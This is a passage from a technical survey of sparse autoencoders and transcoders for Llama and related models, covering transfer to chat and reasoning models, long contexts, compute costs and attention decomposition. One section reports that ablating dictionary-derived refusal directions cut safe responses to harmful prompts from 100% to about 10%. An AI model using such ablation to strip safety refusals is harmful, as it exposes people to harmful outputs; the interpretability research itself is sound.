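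The simplest baseline is to ask the model for the desired behaviour in the prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) compared this with steering by Gemma Scope latents on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Choosing latents with labelled data, instead of descriptions written by a language model, made steering much more effective than earlier work had reported, but still less effective than prompting. This result is for Gemma, and showing that Llama Scope's latents are a good way to steer Llama would require the same comparison on Llama.

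## Do they work on chat models, reasoning models and long texts?

OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on the base model's activations, using general text cut to 1,024 tokens. Many users want to study something else, such as the instruct model answering a question, a reasoning model solving a maths problem, or a document many pages long. Whether a dictionary "transfers" to such a case depends on what has changed:

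- The model may differ, as when a dictionary for the base model reads activations from the instruct model.
- The text may differ, with conversations in place of web pages.
- The task may differ. A dictionary can reconstruct the instruct model's activations well and still have no latent for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain, such as refusing a harmful request.

Many tests change the model and the text together and measure only reconstruction, which leaves the third kind of transfer untested.

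### Llama Scope on the instruct model

OpenMOSS tested the 64 residual-stream dictionaries, one for each layer at each width, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training. The test text was 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Only the last layer's dictionaries did clearly worse than on the base model. That layer's output feeds directly into the next-token prediction, so instruction training probably changes its activations most.

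L15R-32x has a lower Delta LM loss on the instruct model (0.090) than on the model it was trained on (0.162), but this doesn't necessarily mean that it suits the instruct model better. Delta LM loss depends on how sure the language model is of the next token as well as on the size of the reconstruction error. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the error cuts the correct token's lead by 1 in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The loss rises by 0.004 if the lead was 6, but by 0.62 if the two tokens were tied. OpenMOSS's two figures come from different models on different texts, so the lower one could reflect more predictable text or a less sensitive model.

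Delta LM loss also improved while the fit got worse in an experiment that kept the text fixed. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B, a model about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and another on its instruct version. Both used the residual stream at a middle layer and text from the Pile, a public collection. On that text, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.12 on the base model and 0.10 on the instruct model, but its explained variance fell from 68% to 61% and its average number of active latents rose from 95 to 126.

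A fairer test applies both dictionaries to the same model and the same text. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B Instruct, which exclude a small number of unusually long activation vectors.

| Text | Loss with no dictionary | Delta LM loss, base dictionary | Delta LM loss, instruct dictionary | Explained variance, base dictionary | Explained variance, instruct dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
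| The Pile | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 61% | 69% |
| The model's own answers | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 50% | 54% |
| Users' prompts | 3.25 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 52% | 63% |

The base dictionary explained 5 to 10 percentage points less of the variance than the instruct dictionary, but it hurt the model's predictions only slightly more. Both dictionaries did worse on instruction data than on the Pile, so some of the error comes from the type of text.

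On users' prompts, a reconstruction that missed about half of the variance did not increase the model's loss. Kissane and colleagues warn that the loss on these tokens is hard to interpret, because instruction training does not teach a model to predict what users write. If OpenMOSS's WildChat average includes users' messages, those messages may have helped lower it.

Transfer can also fail. On Google's Gemma v1 2B, using the base model's dictionary on the instruct model raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. Another weak point is the long vectors, which make up less than 1% of activations and come mostly from start-of-text tokens and line breaks. When Kissane and colleagues put them back into the Mistral test, the base dictionary's explained variance fell to 32%.

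Training the dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the instruct model's activations, compared with 800 million in the original run, brought explained variance back to 65%. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the repaired dictionary's latents were as interpretable as those of one trained from scratch. A group using a Llama Scope dictionary on the instruct model could try the same repair with well under 1% as many tokens as the original training used.

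### How much comes from the model and how much from the text

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed the text and the model one at a time. They used EleutherAI's sparsify to train dictionaries on three layers each of six base models, including layers 11, 18 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and a K of 100, and trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

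They then measured the share of variance that the dictionaries left unexplained. Moving from web text to chat logs on the base model added about 5 percentage points, and switching to the instruct model on the same chat logs added another 2 or 3. The change of text therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where the unexplained share barely rose. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training text of Qwen's base models.

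Dictionaries trained directly on the instruct models and chat logs reconstructed activations about 9 points better than the transferred ones, even with only a quarter as many training tokens. A base dictionary is still usable on a chat model.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether the transfer succeeds because the two models' activations are nearly identical. They ran the same text through the base and instruct versions of each model. On about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the squared distance from the instruct activation to its reconstruction was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance from the instruct activation to the base one, so the dictionary captured part of the difference between the two models.

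Many of the active latents differed between the two versions of a token. The number of latents active on both versions, divided by the number active on either, was 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per token, the two versions shared only about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. A Llama Scope latent's description comes from the base model's activations, so it may be wrong for the instruct model.

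The overlap figures may exaggerate the drift. When two latents have similar directions, a small shift in the activation can swap one for the other without changing what the model represents. Comparing the results with those from random shifts of the same size would show how much of the drift comes from such swaps.

### Could features that arose in tuning be missing?

Reconstruction scores are poor at revealing missing features because they average over all tokens. Suppose instruction training creates a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a fifth of the activation's squared length on those tokens. A dictionary that missed it completely would lose 0.002 percentage points of explained variance, which OpenMOSS's WildChat test could not have detected.

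Refusal allows a more direct test because a single direction largely controls it. Galichin and colleagues took a dictionary trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model and picked the 64 latents whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. They then looked for the combination of those latents' decoder directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction when they chose the latents using the instruct model's activations, and 0.34 when they used the base model's. Only five of the 64 latents were the same in both sets.

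Removing the first combination from the instruct model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the combination chosen from the base model's activations left about 70% of the responses safe, and adding it almost never caused a refusal.

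So the base model's dictionary already contained directions that the instruct model uses to refuse. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. That 74% could be spread over many other latents or missing from the dictionary.

Crosscoders are a more direct way to look for new features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a crosscoder as one dictionary learned for both models, in which each latent has a direction in the base model and another in the tuned model. A latent that matters only in the tuned model may be a new feature. Earlier work with crosscoders reported such latents for using tools and for apologising. However, the results depend on the training method, and the 2025 paper examines false findings that the usual sparsity penalty can produce.

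SKwra's *Safety Dictionary Top-K* is a simpler version for Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of 65,536 latents for the residual stream after layers 27 and 31. Half of each training batch came from the base model and half from the instruct model. Each latent has only one direction, so a researcher can compare how often it is active in the two models, but cannot see a feature's direction shift between them as they could with a crosscoder.

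### Training on chat data

The other option is to train the dictionary on the tuned model from the start, as Zhao and colleagues at Meta did with the transcoders they used to check reasoning steps. Groups that do this must decide how much of the training text should be conversation.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes tests of different training data for sparse autoencoders at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Goodfire tried web text, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations with chatbots), and mixtures. The chat logs alone gave the best latents for steering a chat model. Goodfire suspects that many influential latents are active on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak, which do not occur in web text. Mixtures produced a wider range of latents, but more of them were dead or rarely active, and the interpretable ones seemed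 less suitable for steering. Goodfire guesses that spreading a fixed amount of text over more features gives each feature too few examples.

This advice is useful, but it rests partly on what Goodfire calls its qualitative impression. Goodfire's later dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, averages 91 active latents per token, according to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025). Goodfire removed harmful latents before release, and these and the dead latents together made up about 30% of the dictionary. A researcher who finds no latent for a harmful subject therefore cannot conclude that training did not produce one.

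Independent groups have tended to train on mixtures of general and chat text. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained a dictionary with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one GPU and 500 million tokens. About 64% of the text came from the Pile, 35% from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1% from examples of misaligned behaviour. The paper finds its steering directions by other means and uses the dictionary's latents only to look up text that might explain them.

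How text is fed to the model may matter as much as its source. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, criticise the common practice of joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of equal length. A token near the start of one conversation can then attend to the unrelated conversation before it, which adds noise to the activations. Their method, FAST, feeds each conversation to the model separately, in the format used in its instruction training.

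On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's latents met the paper's standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two baselines trained on blocks of text. One baseline trained on the same conversations as FAST, so the choice of text alone does not explain the gain. But every run used only 41 million tokens, a twentieth of what OpenMOSS used for an 8x dictionary, and the gap might shrink with more training.

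OpenMOSS cut each document separately for Llama Scope, so Li and colleagues' criticism of suites that join documents does not apply to it, though they list it as one. Llama Scope is weak on chat because its training data included no conversations in the chat format.

### Llama Scope R1

Llama Scope R1 is for a model with a further round of training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. OpenMOSS trained each dictionary in the set on 800 million tokens in one of three mixtures:

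- only SlimPajama
- only OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions
- 400 million tokens of each

The design makes it possible to separate the effects of the model and the text. Galichin and colleagues had to use their own dictionaries for this. The SlimPajama-only set uses the same text source, number of tokens and width as the 8x Llama Scope dictionaries, so comparing the two would mainly show what the reasoning training changed. Comparing the three mixtures would show what the text changed. OpenMOSS's repository contains the dictionaries but no results from these comparisons.

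Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* takes a similar approach to the full R1, with one dictionary trained on OpenR1-Math and one on a more general set of reasoning examples.

Neuronpedia's page for the maths-only Llama Scope R1 dictionary at layer 15 lists SlimPajama as the training text, but the file path on the same page gives the amount of SlimPajama as zero. The dictionary's example texts all come from 24,576 maths excerpts of 128 tokens each, about 3 million tokens in total, so they cannot show whether a latent also responds to other subjects. Latent 867, for instance, is described as "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants", but it might also respond to chemistry or computer code.

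The context length is a second limitation. Neuronpedia lists it as 1,024 tokens, and R1-style solutions are often much longer. If OpenMOSS truncated them as it had truncated SlimPajama's documents, the training data left out the later passages of long solutions, where a model is more likely to check its work or abandon an approach.

### Do reasoning models have reasoning latents?

Llama Scope R1 is a natural place to look for backtracking, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B without a dictionary. They recorded activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking passage and subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning texts. This gave them a direction they could add to the model's activations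 while it generated text.

They computed this direction twice at layer 10, once from the reasoning model's activations and once from the base model's activations on the same texts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model backtrack more but did not make the base model backtrack at all. The direction from the base model did not directly favour words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that reasoning training connected to backtracking.

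This supports using base dictionaries on reasoning models, since the direction existed before the extra training. It also shows a limit of the dictionaries' descriptions. The base model does not use the direction to backtrack, so studying that model alone would not reveal this role.

Sparse dictionaries may also be poorly suited to this direction. Ward and colleagues found it across much of the text, including places with no backtracking, and concluded that it is probably one of several signals involved in backtracking. A dictionary is built to find directions that are rarely active, so it may split a common one among many latents. Ward and colleagues studied only this reasoning model.

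*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests the usual way of finding reasoning latents, which is to compare activations on reasoning text and ordinary text and pick the latents that differ most. But reasoning text has characteristic words, such as "wait", "but" and "let", and a latent that merely detects one of them would also be picked.

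Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such latents. Suppose the activations in reasoning text have two parts, each with a strength of 1. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along a single direction. The other varies with the content and is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, at about 0.1 each. With an L1 penalty of weight 1, the best sparse code subtracts 0.5 from every value and sets values below 0.5 to zero. This leaves the cue at 0.5 and almost nothing of the varying part. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

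They then took the 100 latents that differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For each of the others, a language model wrote ordinary text that activated the latent and reworded reasoning passages so that they did not activate it. No latent passed all the tests, and a small steering experiment barely changed the model's scores.

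Their standard is strict because it requires that a latent not depend on wording at all, and a latent that detects "wait" could still play some part in how a model reasons. The test is most useful for checking claims. Before naming a "reasoning latent" found in Llama Scope R1 by comparing maths solutions with web text, researchers should at least insert the words that activate it most strongly into ordinary sentences and see whether it still activates.

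### Long texts

Long documents change the activations even when the model and the kind of text stay the same. Attention can draw on more earlier tokens in a longer text, so a token's vector at position 8,000 may combine information in ways that did not occur in the 1,024-token texts used for training.

OpenMOSS tested its dictionaries on texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. Reconstruction error rose by 12%, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. For a dictionary with an EV of 0.70, that increase in error lowers the EV to about 0.66. With TopK instead of the fixed threshold, the number of active latents would have stayed at 50.

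This is a modest loss, and a researcher working with a few pages of text can probably ignore it. But Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, 16 times the length that OpenMOSS tested, and the result doesn't show whether the error levels off or keeps growing. Long conversations with the instruct model also involve a different model, different text and greater length, and the effects of these changes may add up.

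Some later groups have trained on longer texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used sequences of 4,096 tokens for its dictionaries on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and SKwra used the same length. For a fixed number of tokens, longer sequences reduce the variety of the training text. If every document fills the sequence length, 800 million tokens cover about 780,000 documents at 1,024 tokens each but only about 195,000 at 4,096.

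## How close did modest compute come to the large laboratories?

Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B about as completely as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 9B, and anyone can download it. By a rough estimate, OpenMOSS used only a few percent of Google's computing power, mainly because it trained each dictionary at a single sparsity level, on less text, and at moderate widths. By the end of 2025, Google had pulled well ahead again, and OpenMOSS was working on a new kind of dictionary for attention.

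### Why activations are the bottleneck

According to OpenMOSS, a token of training text takes up about 2 bytes, while its activation vector at one place in Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 8 kilobytes. The 1.6 billion tokens used to train each 32x dictionary are therefore about 3 GB of text but 13 TB of activations. Storing those activations for all 96 places in the model would take about 1.3 petabytes, and the transcoders would also need the MLP inputs.

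A project can save its activations before training or compute them during training. Lieberum and colleagues at Google saved theirs at 32-bit precision, and the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes. Training a single dictionary without waiting for the disks required reading more than 1 gibibyte per second, so they built servers that let several training runs share each read.

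Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again. Storage suited Google because it trained many dictionaries on the same activations, several for each site and width. Lieberum and colleagues say that computing activations during training makes more sense when disk space is limited or settings are chosen in advance. The second condition applied to Llama Scope, since OpenMOSS used one recipe and one K throughout. Disk space was probably limited too, because few university groups have petabytes of fast storage.

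### How OpenMOSS avoided the storage

OpenMOSS computes the activations while the dictionary trains:

1. Each GPU holds a full copy of Llama and runs it on its own share of the text.
2. The resulting activation vectors go into a buffer, where the program shuffles them.
3. The dictionary trains on batches from the buffer, and the program discards the vectors and computes new ones.

OpenMOSS splits the dictionary itself across the GPUs. With eight GPUs, each would hold 16,384 of a 32x dictionary's 131,072 latents. Each GPU scores its own latents on the whole batch and picks the 50 highest-scoring ones for each token. The overall top 50 must be among these candidates, so the GPUs can find it by exchanging only the candidates. Each GPU then computes its part of the reconstruction, and the program adds the parts together.

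The alternative is to give every GPU a full copy of the dictionary and a different part of the batch. The GPUs would then exchange gradients for all 1.07 billion weights at every step, about 4.3 GB at 32-bit precision. When the GPUs split the dictionary, their largest exchanges are the activation vectors and the reconstructions, about 34 MB each for a batch of 2,048. Lieberum and colleagues split all but their narrowest dictionaries for the same reason.

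According to OpenMOSS, one A100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, is enough to train an SAE on an 8B model this way. The memory requirements are consistent with that. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB, while Llama takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision and a 32x dictionary about 17 GB at 32-bit precision, counting its weights, gradients and the optimiser's two running averages.

OpenMOSS estimates that saving activations first would take a disk of roughly 2 TB that reads at 500 MB per second. That disk would hold only about 250 million vectors, so a run on 800 million tokens would fill it more than three times.

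Because OpenMOSS computed activations during training, it had to run Llama again for each dictionary width. For each token, training takes about six arithmetic operations per dictionary weight, two to compute the output and four to work out the change to the weight. Running Llama takes about two operations per Llama weight for each token. The table uses these estimates for a dictionary halfway through the model.

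| Operations per token | 8x | 32x |
|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Running the first half of Llama | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Share spent on Llama | 83% | 56% |

Running the language model takes most of the arithmetic in training the narrower dictionary. Training both widths from the same pass through the model would have saved about a fifth of the total for that site. Training dictionaries for many layers from one pass, which EleutherAI's library supports, would save more.

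OpenMOSS's current library, Llamascopium, can divide the data, the dictionary and the attention heads among processors in any combination. It runs on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors.

### What Llama Scope probably cost

OpenMOSS trained the 256 dictionaries on about 307 billion activation vectors in total, according to the token counts in its training script. It has not published the GPU hours, but the rules above give a rough estimate of how much computation the training took.

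| Part of the work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training 128 dictionaries at 8x | 0.2 × 10²¹ |
| Training 128 dictionaries at 32x | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Running Llama separately for each dictionary | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 4.0 × 10²¹ |

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and Gemma Scope used more than 20% as many, or about 6.3 × 10²². Llama Scope would then have used about 6% as much compute as Gemma Scope. That share could be as low as 2% if OpenMOSS trained many dictionaries from each pass through Llama.

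Google's published timings support the rule of six operations per weight. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, running at about half their top speed, took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 vectors for a dictionary with 131,072 latents. That is about 5.5 billion operations per token, close to the 5.6 billion the rule predicts for Gemma 2 9B.

An A100 running at half its top 16-bit speed would need about 7,000 hours to train the whole Llama Scope suite, or 37 days on a machine with eight A100s. Training runs often fall short of that speed, and 32-bit arithmetic is slower, so the actual time could be several times longer. A well-equipped university group could still train the suite.

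Google DeepMind (2024) estimates that Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B.

### Llama Scope beside the company dictionaries of 2024

| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope | Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries | GPT-4 dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenMOSS | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Layers | All 32 | All 26 of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of 9B; 3 of 46 in 27B | 1 | 1 |
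| Sites | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders for 2B only | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Widest dictionary | 131,072 | About 1 million | About 34 million | 16 million |
| Language model's weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Dictionary's weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |

Llama Scope has about 21 million latents and 172 billion weights. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents across its three language models, counting each combination of site and width once.

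The comparison is less favorable without the 32 attention dictionaries that OpenMOSS advises against using. They contain 4.2 million latents, and excluding them reduces the total to about 17 million.

Llama Scope matched Gemma Scope on coverage and openness and went further on transcoders. Google trained only one suite of them, for the 2B model, while OpenMOSS trained them for every layer of an 8B model at two widths. In late 2024, this made Llama Scope the better choice for tracing computations through the MLPs of a model that size.

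Width is the clearest difference. The average latent's frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents. With an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on one token in 2,600 in a 32x Llama Scope dictionary, one in 21,000 in a dictionary with a million latents, and one in 680,000 in one with 34 million. The larger dictionaries can therefore represent much rarer subjects. The benefit of the extra latents is less clear, at least for transcoders, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that Llama Scope's wider transcoders contain few additional neuron features.

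Model size is harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI worked on much more capable models than OpenMOSS did, but on one layer each. Google covered three layers of Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in its suite.

Having only one sparsity level is probably a bigger limitation for researchers who use Llama Scope. Google trained several dictionaries with different L0 for each site and width, more than 2,000 in total, so someone who suspects that a Gemma dictionary uses too few latents can compare it with a less sparse one. Llama Scope offers only K = 50, which may be too low.

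Google also used more text, training its 131,072-latent dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, five times as many as Llama Scope used for its 32x dictionaries. Results from Ghosh and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B suggest that the extra text affects reconstruction less than it affects whether a second training run finds the same latents.

Google also documented its work better. Lieberum and colleagues released standard quality measurements for every SAE, a tutorial, and details of their hardware and how they divided up the work. OpenMOSS reported measurements for its whole suite, but its training script no longer runs without changes.

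### Gemma Scope 2

Google widened the gap in December 2025, when it released dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. That is about five times as much data as the first Gemma Scope and at least six times as many parameters as Llama Scope.

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruct versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and transcoders with and without a skip path. Each of these five types comes in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and at two sparsity levels, which makes 20 dictionaries per layer. The five model sizes have 188 layers in total,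 so the base and instruct models together have about 7,500 dictionaries, not counting any extras.

The additional dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 address several of the problems that earlier sections found in Llama Scope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of dictionaries at four depths in each model, with L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 and, on the residual stream, up to a million latents. For one combination of width and L0, the set includes dictionaries trained with several random seeds, so a researcher can download a second dictionary to check whether a latent recurs in another run. For Llama, the researcher would have to train the second dictionary.

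Google also changed how it trains dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues penalise latents that are active too often, which removed every latent active on more than a tenth of tokens. For the instruct models, they started from the base model's dictionary instead of random weights and trained it further on the instruct model's own answers to prompts from public chat collections. Kissane and colleagues had repaired a base dictionary for use with Mistral's instruct model in much the same way.

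The L0 values may still be too low, since the highest target is 150 and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests favoured about 200.

While Google was expanding its suite, the team wrote in its announcement that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", although it hoped that others would find the dictionaries useful. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in tracing large circuits and debugging odd behaviour than in designing new SAEs.

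### Where the companies also run out of compute

Cross-layer transcoders require a lot of compute, even for Google. Each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it can write to. A model with 32 layers therefore needs 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 sets of decoder directions, compared with 32 for ordinary transcoders. With 32,768 latents per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B would have about 75 billion weights, nine times as many as the language model.

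McDougall and colleagues saved compute by starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. They picked latents from each layer, skipping any in later layers that closely matched ones already chosen. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The widest have about 512,000 latents, nominally the same as the cross-layer set that Hanna and Piotrowski trained for Llama 3.2 1B. For this type of dictionary, the Llama releases, though only partly independent, are about as large as Google's.

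### Other releases since Llama Scope

Meta also trained the Llama transcoders that Zhao and colleagues used to check reasoning steps. It used about six times as many training tokens as OpenMOSS did for its 32x transcoders. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that circuit-tracer could load Meta's transcoders, so independent researchers can use them to build attribution graphs.

Alibaba's Qwen team has also released Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. One set is for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

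Individuals can now cover large models too, if they accept a narrow purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is one developer's set of TopK dictionaries for all 64 layers of a 27B model, which is more than three times the size of the model Llama Scope covers. Each dictionary has 40,960 latents and a K of 50, and was trained on 110 million tokens of code, about a seventh of what OpenMOSS used for an 8x dictionary. The set is far less general than Llama Scope because it has only one dictionary per layer and was meant for code.

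### A sparse replacement for attention

After Llama Scope, OpenMOSS worked on attention, which transcoders leave unexplained, rather than training a larger suite of SAEs for a larger Llama. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced Lorsa.

An attention head does two things. It decides which earlier tokens to look at, and it copies information from them to the current token. One head may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share one job, much as neurons do under superposition. Lorsa replaces a layer's 32 heads with thousands of simpler ones, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. The activation of a Lorsa head at token $i$ is

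$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(v \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the layer's input at token $j$, $v$ is the direction the head reads, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes to token $j$. If a head gives a weight of 0.75 to a token where $v \cdot x_j$ is 4, and 0.25 to a token where it is 0, its activation is 3, and it adds 3 times its output direction to the result. As in a TopK dictionary, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the result at each token.

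Lorsa is trained to predict an attention layer's output from its input, as a transcoder does for an MLP. He and colleagues trained it on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. For each Llama layer, they used about 32,000 heads, of which 128 are active on each token. Each layer's Lorsa has about 512 million weights, eight times as many as the original attention layer. The full Llama set has about 16 billion weights, a tenth of Llama Scope's total, and was trained on 800 million tokens.

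When Llama reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the last token. One is active when the number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three. Three other heads identify the second number in the same way. One responds to numbers ending in 2, another to numbers from 55 to 99, and the third to numbers from 38 to 63, which leaves only 62.

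He et al. also compared the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE latents on Pythia-160M, using descriptions and predictions by GPT-4o. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About half of the Lorsa heads corresponded mainly to one of the model's original heads, and the rest combined two or more. The second group is stronger evidence for the method, because studying any single original head would not have revealed those functions.

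Lorsa has serious weaknesses. Most of its heads were inactive, even after a search for better settings. Llama Scope had the same problem with attention outputs, and OpenMOSS's later work on starting weights reduced it. The heads are also not fully independent, because groups of 128 share the weights that determine where they attend. When He and colleagues gave each head a smaller set of its own, performance dropped sharply. In early attempts, they also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as heads do in some of the best-understood attention mechanisms.

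### Complete Replacement Models

The next step was to replace attention and the MLPs at the same time. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) had replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders and traced how the latents influenced one another. It kept the original attention patterns, so its graphs showed that information moved between tokens but not why attention had moved it. Anthropic then worked on this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns by the pairs of features that produce them.

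In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced the Complete Replacement Model, which combines transcoders and Lorsa so that every layer consists of sparse units. The public version is Llama Scope 2, for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

Neuronpedia can generate graphs from this model. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, circles stand for transcoder latents and triangles for Lorsa units. Selecting a triangle shows which earlier tokens contributed to the unit's activation. It also lists the pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token, that contributed most to the unit's attention to that earlier token.

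The suite is small compared with Llama Scope. Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* lists about 16,000 Lorsa units for layer 13, with 64 active per token. If every layer has that many Lorsa units and as many transcoder latents, the suite has about 900,000 units and 6 billion weights, a thirtieth of Llama Scope's. A token can have up to 3,584 active units across the 28 layers, so the graphs need heavy pruning to be readable.

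Replacing everything also puts 56 approximations between the input text and the prediction, and each one receives the errors of those before it. A researcher who finds a path in such a graph still has to change the corresponding activations in the original model and check that its output changes as predicted.
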